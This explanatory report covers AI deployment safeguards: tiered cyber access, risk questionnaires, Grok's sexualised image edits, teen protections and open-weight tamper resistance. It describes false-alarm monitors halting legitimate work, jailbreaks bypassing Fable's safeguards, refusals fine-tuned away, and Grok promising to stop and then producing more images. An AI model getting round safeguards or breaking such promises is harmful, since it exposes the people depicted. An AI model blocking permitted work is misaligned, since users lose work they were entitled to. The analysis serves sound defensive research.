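OpenAI began giving different users different access before it finished assessing Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that security researchers had been complaining that leading models refused too much of their work. On 10 August, three days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also set out two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

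When Astra came out, the public could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes that OpenAI blocked advanced functions such as creating exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A small group of testers got those functions first, and Daybreak Blue members were to follow.

OpenAI measured how much difference Daybreak Blue makes by counting how often Astra completed several kinds of work:

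| Type of work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws. The difference in the first row matters to defenders because a large company may have thousands of suspected flaws and needs to know which ones to fix first. Even for Daybreak Blue users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that went well beyond the programme's purpose.

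Organisations can apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply by proving their identity. Individual members must turn on extra account security, because anyone who took over a trusted account could do whatever its owner can. OpenAI also restricts access from high-risk places and organisations.

The new safeguards renewed the complaint about refusals in a different form, and this time OpenAI raised it first, saying it expected Astra's launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that false alarms could interrupt long tasks, including some unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. Stopping an agent that someone has left working overnight disrupts their work much more than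 refusing one question.

OpenAI has replied that it will adjust the safeguards and admit more people to Daybreak. This helps researchers who can pass the checks, but only a more accurate monitor will help an accountant whose overnight job stopped for no good reason.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for security work. It too is rated Critical. OpenAI trained it to find flaws and confirm that they are exploitable while staying within the limits a researcher sets. At first, only selected customers in Daybreak Red could use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this restriction to fears that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if the wrong people got it.

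Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux operating system and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, soon began releasing fixes.

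The Firefox result is the best argument for giving defenders early access, because it led to repairs that protect people who have never heard of Daybreak. The Linux result is more worrying, because if a model can turn more than half of a large set of known flaws into working exploits, organisations have less time to install a fix once a flaw becomes public. Early access helps the people who write fixes much more than it helps a hospital that takes six months to install them.

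The launch is also in tension with OpenAI's April plan, which rejected limiting the strongest cyber abilities to a few selected organisations. But OpenAI says it will extend GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red, so the two are compatible if the first stage is short.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic divides its users differently, by releasing the same model with two levels of safeguards instead of training a special security model. It releases the model to everyone as Fable and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations as Mythos. The first pair appeared in June 2026, when Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a scheme it ran with the US government to protect important software.

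Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a jailbreak that gets past Fable's safeguards gives the attacker abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users. Soon after the launch, one jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved.

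A separate security model only partly avoids this problem. In ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%. If the two figures are comparable, the public model already has most of the dangerous skill, and OpenAI depends on its safeguards almost as heavily as Anthropic does.

The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic charges the same for both, so nobody has a financial reason to seek the less restricted one. On a test of scientific work with computers, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards therefore barely reduce performance in that kind of work, though a toxicologist's experience may be very different from the average.

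Mythos scored 76.3% on a test of long attack scenarios and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each company used its own set of tasks. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, a less powerful Anthropic model, scored 67.6% on the same test as Mythos. That score is more useful for choosing safeguards, because sending a risky question to a weaker model offers little protection if that model can also do the work. Anthropic therefore requires security teams to apply for advanced cyber functions on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as well.

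Anthropic still supervises users with trusted access. By default, it keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. Some companies cannot accept this because the material includes their customers' secrets, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automatic checks on data stored on the companies' own computers. Until it is ready, eligible security customers who already had a no-retention agreement can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. This may be necessary to keep them as customers, but it means Anthropic has the least information about some of the users who get the most dangerous functions.

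### Why biology and cybersecurity get different treatment

By late 2026, the two companies had arrived at similar arrangements:

| | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Biology at OpenAI | Astra, without help for risky laboratory work | Organisations in the biology programme |
| Biology at Anthropic | Fable 5.2, with safeguards on risky subjects | Organisations in the life sciences programme, using Mythos 5.2 |
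| Cybersecurity at OpenAI | Astra, mainly for defensive work | Individuals and organisations in Daybreak Blue; selected Daybreak Red customers for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cybersecurity at Anthropic | Fable 5.2, with safeguards on risky subjects | Organisations in the cyber programme, using Mythos 5.2 or smaller models |

OpenAI gives Astra a more serious rating in cybersecurity than in biology, yet it offers advanced cybersecurity help to individuals and reserves the equivalent biology help for organisations. The rating describes what the model can do, but how widely a developer should share an ability also depends on who else needs it and what they could do with it.

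Harmful requests are somewhat easier to recognise in biology than in cybersecurity. Captopril and live vaccines show that the boundary is blurred, but detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen is a small part of biology, and most biologists never ask for it. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do most of the same work. Both have to find the flaw, and both may need to show that it can be exploited. They differ in whether they have permission to test the system, which a filter cannot determine from the request. Checking identities and watching how a project develops over time are therefore more useful in cybersecurity than blocking a subject.

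There are also far more cyber defenders than laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens. Every bank, hospital and software maker has systems to protect, as do the volunteers who maintain free software, so a programme for large institutions would leave most defenders out. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries at once. Many of the pathogen laboratories already have safety officers and official permits that a developer can check.

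Restrictions may also have to last longer in biology than in cybersecurity, where they can end once defenders have used their head start to catch up. Once Mozilla has repaired the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, for example, a criminal with the same model can no longer use them against anyone who has updated. There is no comparable repair for the human body, so a biological restriction may have to stay until much slower defences are in place. Governments can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines, but this takes years, and a new pathogen may get past all of these defences.

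The difference is one of degree. Old industrial equipment may never get a fix, so a head start doesn't help its owners. A long restriction in biology can also harm people, if it slows down a vaccine or keeps a small laboratory in a poor country out of a programme designed for large American ones. OpenAI's decision to admit only organisations is easiest to defend while it has no good way to vet a biologist who works alone. If it finds one, that biologist has as good a claim to access as the independent security researcher who can already apply to Daybreak Blue.

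## Harms that depend on the application

Most everyday harms depend on the product where the model's output appears, unlike help with growing a pathogen. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of invented facts, which matter a great deal when a model summarises search results but perhaps not at all when it helps someone brainstorm a story.

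The harm from bias also depends on the application. A model that always makes the doctor a man produces a dull story, but the same habit in hiring software can keep a woman from getting a job. An assistant that gives a customer their own address is doing its job, but giving that address to a stalker leaks private data. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be a swimwear advert or a photo of a teacher that a pupil has altered without her consent. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be frustrated with a tax return or may be suicidal.

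The developer can still reduce some of these harms in every product at once. For example, it can train the model to make things up less often. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that the company filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data. But someone has to look at each product to decide what other safeguards it needs.

### From a use to its risks

Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM identify risks by starting from what a company wants to do with a model, whereas the methods described earlier mostly start from the model itself. They argue that taxonomies list risks without showing which ones apply to a particular product, and that benchmarks tend to measure a model without regard to its use.

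They propose a set of questionnaires to fill this gap. To build a small version, they took five risks from an IBM taxonomy: invented facts, toxic output, manipulation through malicious prompts, personal information in the data, and limits in the model's licence. Five specialists then wrote down 14 conditions under which these risks might arise, and the researchers turned the conditions into plain questions. A company would use them as follows:

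1. The product's owner describes the problem to solve, the expected users, the people it could affect without their ever using it, and the data that will go in.
2. The owner answers questions about the use, such as whether malicious outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs. This takes no training in data science.
3. Once the company has chosen a model, a data scientist reads its documentation and answers questions about the model, such as whether its developer screened the training data for abusive content.
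4. Someone checks that the model's terms permit this use.
5. The answers flag potential risks, and reviewers use the owner's description to decide which of them are relevant.
6. The company chooses tests and safeguards for the relevant risks.

At the third step, "Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer. Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag the risk, because there is no evidence against it, but they leave the final decision to the company. This rule is sensible because otherwise a model with no documentation would look safer than one whose developer had reported a problem.

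The answers about the model also carry over to the company's next product, so only the questions about the use need new answers.

Piorkowski and colleagues illustrate the method with a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre, but report no trial in a real company. They do not explain how to rank the risks, and they leave out harms that do not come from a single part of the system, such as effects on jobs. The number of conditions could also be a problem. At 14 conditions for five risks, the 1,725 entries in the AI Risk Repository would need more than 4,800 conditions, whereas its 24 subdomains would need about 67. A usable questionnaire would therefore have to use broad headings and leave the detail to the reviewers.

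### A benefits adviser and a story-writing tool

Suppose a charity wants a chatbot that tells people which state benefits they can claim, and a small company wants a tool that helps people write stories. Both choose the same hosted model, so their data scientists give the same answers about it. The answers about the use are very different, and lead to different tests and safeguards:

| Risk | Benefits adviser | Story-writing tool |
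|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Test it on cases that human advisers have already solved; make it quote the current official rule and pass unclear cases to a person | Usually leave it alone, because invention is the purpose |
| Bias | Submit the same case under different names and in imperfect English; correct any differences in the advice | Look for stereotypes across many stories; let writers specify their characters |
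| Privacy leaks | Try to extract one user's details from another's account; delete records of income and illness as soon as possible | Run the same test; keep unpublished drafts out of training unless the writer agrees |
| Sexual content | Block all of it, since nobody needs it here | Allow it in adult fiction; block anything involving children or real people |
| Users in distress | Test with people who mention debt or eviction; offer a crisis line and a quick route to an adviser | Test long conversations in which a character's despair starts to sound like the writer's own |

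A safeguard designed for one product could ruin another. A story tool that had to quote an official source for every statement would be useless, and a filter that reacted to every mention of death would make it impossible to write a murder mystery. If the developer applied either safeguard to the model itself, it would affect every product built on that model.

Which mistakes to count depends on how the model is used. Suppose a charity uses a model to answer 10,000 questions a month about eligibility for benefits, and 2% of the answers, or 200, are wrong. Some people hear that they qualify when they do not, and the benefits office will probably correct this when they apply. Others hear that they do not qualify when they do, so they never apply and nobody discovers the error. The charity should therefore measure the two kinds of mistake separately, rather than rely on a general accuracy score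 that combines them, and set a much stricter limit for telling eligible people that they do not qualify.

Chatbots have already caused trouble by giving bad advice. Piorkowski and colleagues cite failures including a New York City chatbot that gave false information about the city's laws and an Air Canada chatbot whose bad advice on tickets left the airline liable.

### What the developer and the application builder each do

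Partnership on AI treats companies that build applications as a separate group from the companies that provide the models. With a hosted model, neither has enough information or control to do all the work:

| | Model's developer | Company building the application |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The training data, its own test results and requests from many customers | Its users, their complaints and often what happens after an answer |
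| What it usually cannot see | Who the final user is and what depends on the answer | The training data and most of the developer's tests |
| What it can change | The model, the filters on its servers and the terms of use | The instructions to the model, the sources it consults, who may use the product and when a person takes over |
| What it should test | General weaknesses and foreseeable misuse | The finished product, with realistic users and cases |

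Partnership on AI advises developers of the most advanced hosted models to test them before release for fairness, harmful output, and problems in both intended and foreseeable unintended uses. Developers should also study what could happen when others build the model into unexpected products. They should document their methods, results and limitations, and what they did about the problems they found.

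The charity needs that documentation to cover what the developer removed from the training data, how error rates vary by language and subject, and which uses the developer's terms forbid. It should also list which safeguards run automatically and which the customer has to add. Without that list, the story company may assume that the hosted model blocks sexual content about real people, while the developer assumes that its customers block it. The developer should also announce changes to the model, because the charity's test results may no longer hold after an update.

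Companies that adapt downloadable models take on more of the developer's work.

### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave its users a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok, a chatbot from its sister company xAI. Users could put someone in a bikini or a sexual pose with a text request. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced up to 9 January. The Center estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that showed children.

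The estimate for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it roughly a fifth too high or too low. Also, not every sexualised image is illegal. But nearly two-thirds of the feature's output was sexualised, so making such images was one of its main uses.

xAI appears to have known about the risk. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation for *The Washington Post*, report that the company embraced sexual material and ignored internal warnings. heise online's *Media report* adds from the same investigation that the largest AI companies typically have strict rules for editing images, partly to prevent this kind of abuse. X, xAI and Elon Musk did not respond to requests for comment.

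X's formal risk assessments missed the problem. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. A model's risks can go unassessed in this way when one company develops it and another puts it in a product, even if both have the same owner.

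According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes. This safeguard limited how much of the body a picture could show, but much of the harm came from altering a real person's photo without consent. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, is suing over such images. She told CBS, in an interview that PBS quoted, that Grok confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, then produced more. For such a promise to work as a safeguard, the system must store the refusal and check it before making the next image.

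On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, as Newswav reports. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but having a subscription does not mean that the person in the photo has agreed to the edit. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X added technical restrictions on undressing people. It ultimately imposed a worldwide block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind where they are illegal. Such a block will stop some harmless edits, such as a swimwear shop's, but this is a small loss compared with the harm of undressing people without their consent.

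Even then, the safeguard did not cover everything. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. A company that offers the same model through several products has to add the safeguard to each one and remove the images people have already made.

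Regulators have acted more slowly than X. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on 12 January and had narrowed it to illegal content by 14 October, but had not yet made a finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A launch like Grok's would probably violate the ban. Vergnolle, however, questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

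### Teenagers and users in distress

OpenAI makes both the ChatGPT application and the model behind it, so it could see and change much more than a company that only supplies a model. Its protections for teenagers still came late. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* describes several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that the chatbot encouraged teenagers to take their own lives or responded badly to suicidal feelings. OpenAI has denied the allegations in one of these cases, which concerns the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

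The general danger was known before these cases. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its published safety document listed encouragement of self-harm among the harmful content the company had considered. It was also easy to foresee that teenagers would use a chatbot that helps with homework. But testing a model by asking for harmful advice in a single message does not show how it will respond to a lonely 15-year-old who has talked to it every night for months.

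OpenAI added the matching safeguards gradually. It first committed to predicting users' ages, offering parental controls and ruling out flirtatious conversation with minors. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, it published rules for how its models should treat users under 18 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) connects the change to several tragedies and growing pressure from lawmakers, educators and child safety advocates.

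ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, describe it as a mode that starts automatically for known or suspected teenagers. It has stricter content safeguards, more study tools, notifications for parents and limits on how much the chatbot may act like a human. Those limits address emotional attachment, which a filter for dangerous advice would miss. Notifications help teenagers whose parents respond well, but may stop those who are afraid of their parents from asking for help.

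This mode depends on identifying the right users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that age prediction correctly classifies 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults. It would put 90 teenagers and 90 adults in the teen mode, and leave 10 teenagers without its protections. Adults therefore need an easy way to correct a mistake, even though proving their age means giving up some privacy.

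OpenAI could have avoided the problem by keeping teenagers off ChatGPT, but its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against this, noting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. That is a good reason not to ban them, but it provides little information about the smaller number who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. Torney and Radesky support a separate experience for minors and want evidence that the new protections work.

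Other companies' products need protections too, because changes to the ChatGPT application do not affect a homework app that uses OpenAI's models through an API. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced written safety policies for developers of such products. They can give the policies to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model, which then uses them to classify content. Developers may be better placed than OpenAI to apply the policies, since the developer of a school's app can get pupils' ages from the school instead of estimating them.

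A mode for teenagers does not protect a 40-year-old who is thinking about suicide. People in that position are likely to use the charity's benefits adviser, because many of its users will be short of money and some will be about to lose their homes. The developer can train the model to recognise signs of distress and respond with care, but only the charity can make sure that a human adviser is on duty to take over the conversation.

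## Open-weight models, where most safeguards can be removed

The charity could also build its benefits adviser on a downloaded model, which would keep its clients' details on its own computers. It would then have to supply its own filters and monitoring, because the developer's do not come with the weights. The charity will probably add them, since it wants the adviser to be safe, but a fraudster who downloads the same model won't. The developer has no record of what he asks and no account to ban.

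A developer can publish filters alongside a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable but notes that anyone who has the model can easily switch them off.

The developer can't recall an open-weight model either. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Four months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. If testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch.

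### How users remove refusals

Refusal training comes with the downloaded model, but fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research describing fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. After OpenAI trained refusals out of gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and stayed as capable as before.

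Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but one person can remove them and share the altered model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Attackers may also be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, so publishing it can weaken other companies' safeguards.

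In the invented example from earlier, a filter and account monitoring with unrelated mistakes let through 2% of attempts on a hosted model. Once the weights are public, it is safest to assume that every attempt gets through:

| Version of the model | Share let through | Added chance of success | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with the filter and monitoring | 2% | 2 in 1,000 | 0.04 |
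| Downloadable | All | 2 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Downloadable, with less dangerous ability | All | 0.5 in 1,000 | 0.5 |

The developer can no longer reduce the share that safeguards let through, so it has to reduce how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success. Cutting the added chance from 2 to 0.5 in 1,000 cuts the added attacks from 2 to 0.5 a year. That would meet a limit of one added attack a year, but it is still more than twelve times the figure for the hosted model with its full abilities.

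### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A model that never learned a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one that learned it and refuses to discuss it, because the attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much harder by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on all the data, and for others they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

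The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. On the harder version of the test, the models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

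Ordinary fine-tuning didn't weaken the filtering either. After training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the dangerous subject than before. The same training quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material. This resistance is useful for a hospital that wants to adapt a model to write medical notes without removing its safeguards.

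But 10,000 training steps is not a large obstacle for a serious attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that training for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They think getting good training material would be harder, since the harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible for a lone amateur, but a state weapons programme already has the material.

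When the researchers supplied the summary of a relevant scientific paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. A person who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model, so this weakness matters most when the paper is easy to find and hard to understand.

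Filtering training data seems to work against harmful knowledge but not against harmful tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Abusive behavior doesn't require specialized knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model from earlier research, trained on data without toxic text, did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering works for hacking as an open question, since attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

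Removing only some of the biology from a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, probably because half of a large dataset is enough to learn from.

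### Newer attempts to make models resist tampering

Research in 2026 has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with a leading unlearning method in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the ability after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after whole documents were removed. Relative to the computing power used to train them, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the ability, though filtering weakened more slowly with size than unlearning did.

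*DETER* (2026) trains a model to do worse on documents about an unwanted subject while it learns from ordinary text during pretraining. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for that subject. In a model with 113 million weights, the method made later fine-tuning harder even when the medical documents stayed in the ordinary data. Also filtering them out greatly reduced the damage to the model's general performance, probably because the model was no longer learning and unlearning the same material. The largest model in the study had about a billion weights, and the paper cautions that the results may not extend to larger models or to dangerous knowledge.

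The models O'Brien and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards. M4, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 2.7 trillion weights, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. That is nearly 400 times as many as theirs.

Tamper-resistant training after pretraining has a poor record. Some methods train a model against a simulated attacker that repeatedly alters it, so that its safeguards survive later tampering. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer should therefore have someone else attack its safeguard before relying on it.

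O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false facts about biological threats by mixing documents with deliberate errors into the last stage of pretraining. This slowed later attacks slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough biology from the false documents to guess the right answers.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open models to invest in safeguards inside the model, though it describes these approaches as promising but early-stage. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best hope to make removal too burdensome for most attackers. Such safeguards are useful against amateurs, but they don't justify publishing a model whose full abilities would be catastrophic if misused.

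### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish is not enough to judge its risks. That version may give few harmful answers only because nobody has removed its refusals yet. The developer also has to try to make a copy of the model as dangerous as possible and measure the result.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They then trained one copy, with access to a web browser, to perform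 as well as possible in biology, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 was useful because OpenAI had already judged that model below its "High" threshold.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
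|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test and worse on the others | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests by SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser |
| Hacking | Never better, and often worse | Not tested |

In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker breaking into a company's live network would risk being noticed long before then.

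According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High". On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

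This was far better evidence than a refusal rate. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they may have underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make it, since their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers will also have better methods next year, and the weights will still be available. A developer of an open model therefore needs a wide gap between its test result and the threshold, whereas the developer of a hosted model can test again and tighten its filters after release.

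The study also shows that this kind of test is possible, so skipping it is harder to excuse. Of the leading open-weight models Casper and colleagues looked at, gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Few companies can match OpenAI's training budget, but a smaller developer can start with a ready-made set of attacks such as the one in *TamperBench*.

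### The dispute over marginal risk

Defenders of open models argue that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this case by asking, for each alleged danger, what people could do with existing tools such as search engines, how well existing defences coped and what evidence there was of additional harm. They found that most research had not answered these questions, although the evidence was stronger for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

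In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

Both conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, but hosted models have since become much more dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If that still holds, a downloadable model with Astra's hacking skills would appear between March and September 2027. Waiting for proof of harm is risky because nobody could withdraw the model that caused it.

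The result of a marginal-risk test also depends on what the open model is compared with. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted model. This is fair if jailbreaks are easy. But as hosted safeguards improve, attackers get less from hosted models, and releasing an equally capable open model adds more risk. Testers found very few serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's newest classifier system, so comparing a new open model with an unprotected hosted one would now understate the risk added by releasing it.

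Comparing a model only with other open ones can hide a rise in total risk, as it can with hosted models. Suppose four companies each publish a model that raises the chance of success by 0.5 in 1,000. Each release adds 0.5 attacks a year and stays under a limit of one, but together they add 2. Companies can lower the total from hosted models by fixing their filters or retiring old models, but the total from open models can fall only if outside defences improve. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Low marginal risk is a good reason not to panic about a model, but a developer also needs a limit that stays the same when others publish stronger models.

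Openness has benefits besides privacy that must be weighed against the danger. Independent researchers used DeepSeek's R1 to study the safety of a model close to the best available, with more freedom than they would have had on a company's servers. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or shuts down. Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who may use AI. A hosted research programme can provide some of these benefits, but the company that runs it decides who can take part.

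Most of these benefits don't depend on the most dangerous abilities. The charity needs a model that can interpret benefit rules, but the model doesn't need to be able to design a pathogen. If a developer can remove a narrow ability and leave the rest, as filtering may allow in biology, it can keep much of the benefit of openness with less risk. Hacking ability is much harder to remove without affecting the rest.

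### Releasing in stages, and the duties of others

Casper and colleagues recommend gradual access, which can include offering a model on the developer's own servers before publishing its weights. Letting testers fine-tune the hosted model makes this trial more like what will happen after publication. But a careful criminal has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded, so a trial without visible misuse is weak evidence that nobody intends harm.

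Some researchers are looking for a stage between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two must exchange data for every token the model generates, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model. Another proposal is to publish the weights in encrypted form, so that only the developer can prepare requests for the model. Current methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a large model has. For now, hosting is the only practical intermediate stage before publishing a large model's weights.

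Once a model's weights are published, other organisations control much of what happens to it. Partnership on AI assigns duties to the original developer, the companies that adapt the model, and the websites that host it. A hosting website can set rules for what people may upload, ask for documentation, and take down versions made for abuse. But Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify forbidden models among the many they host. Researchers are working on ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, which would help a site check the descendants of a dangerous model first.

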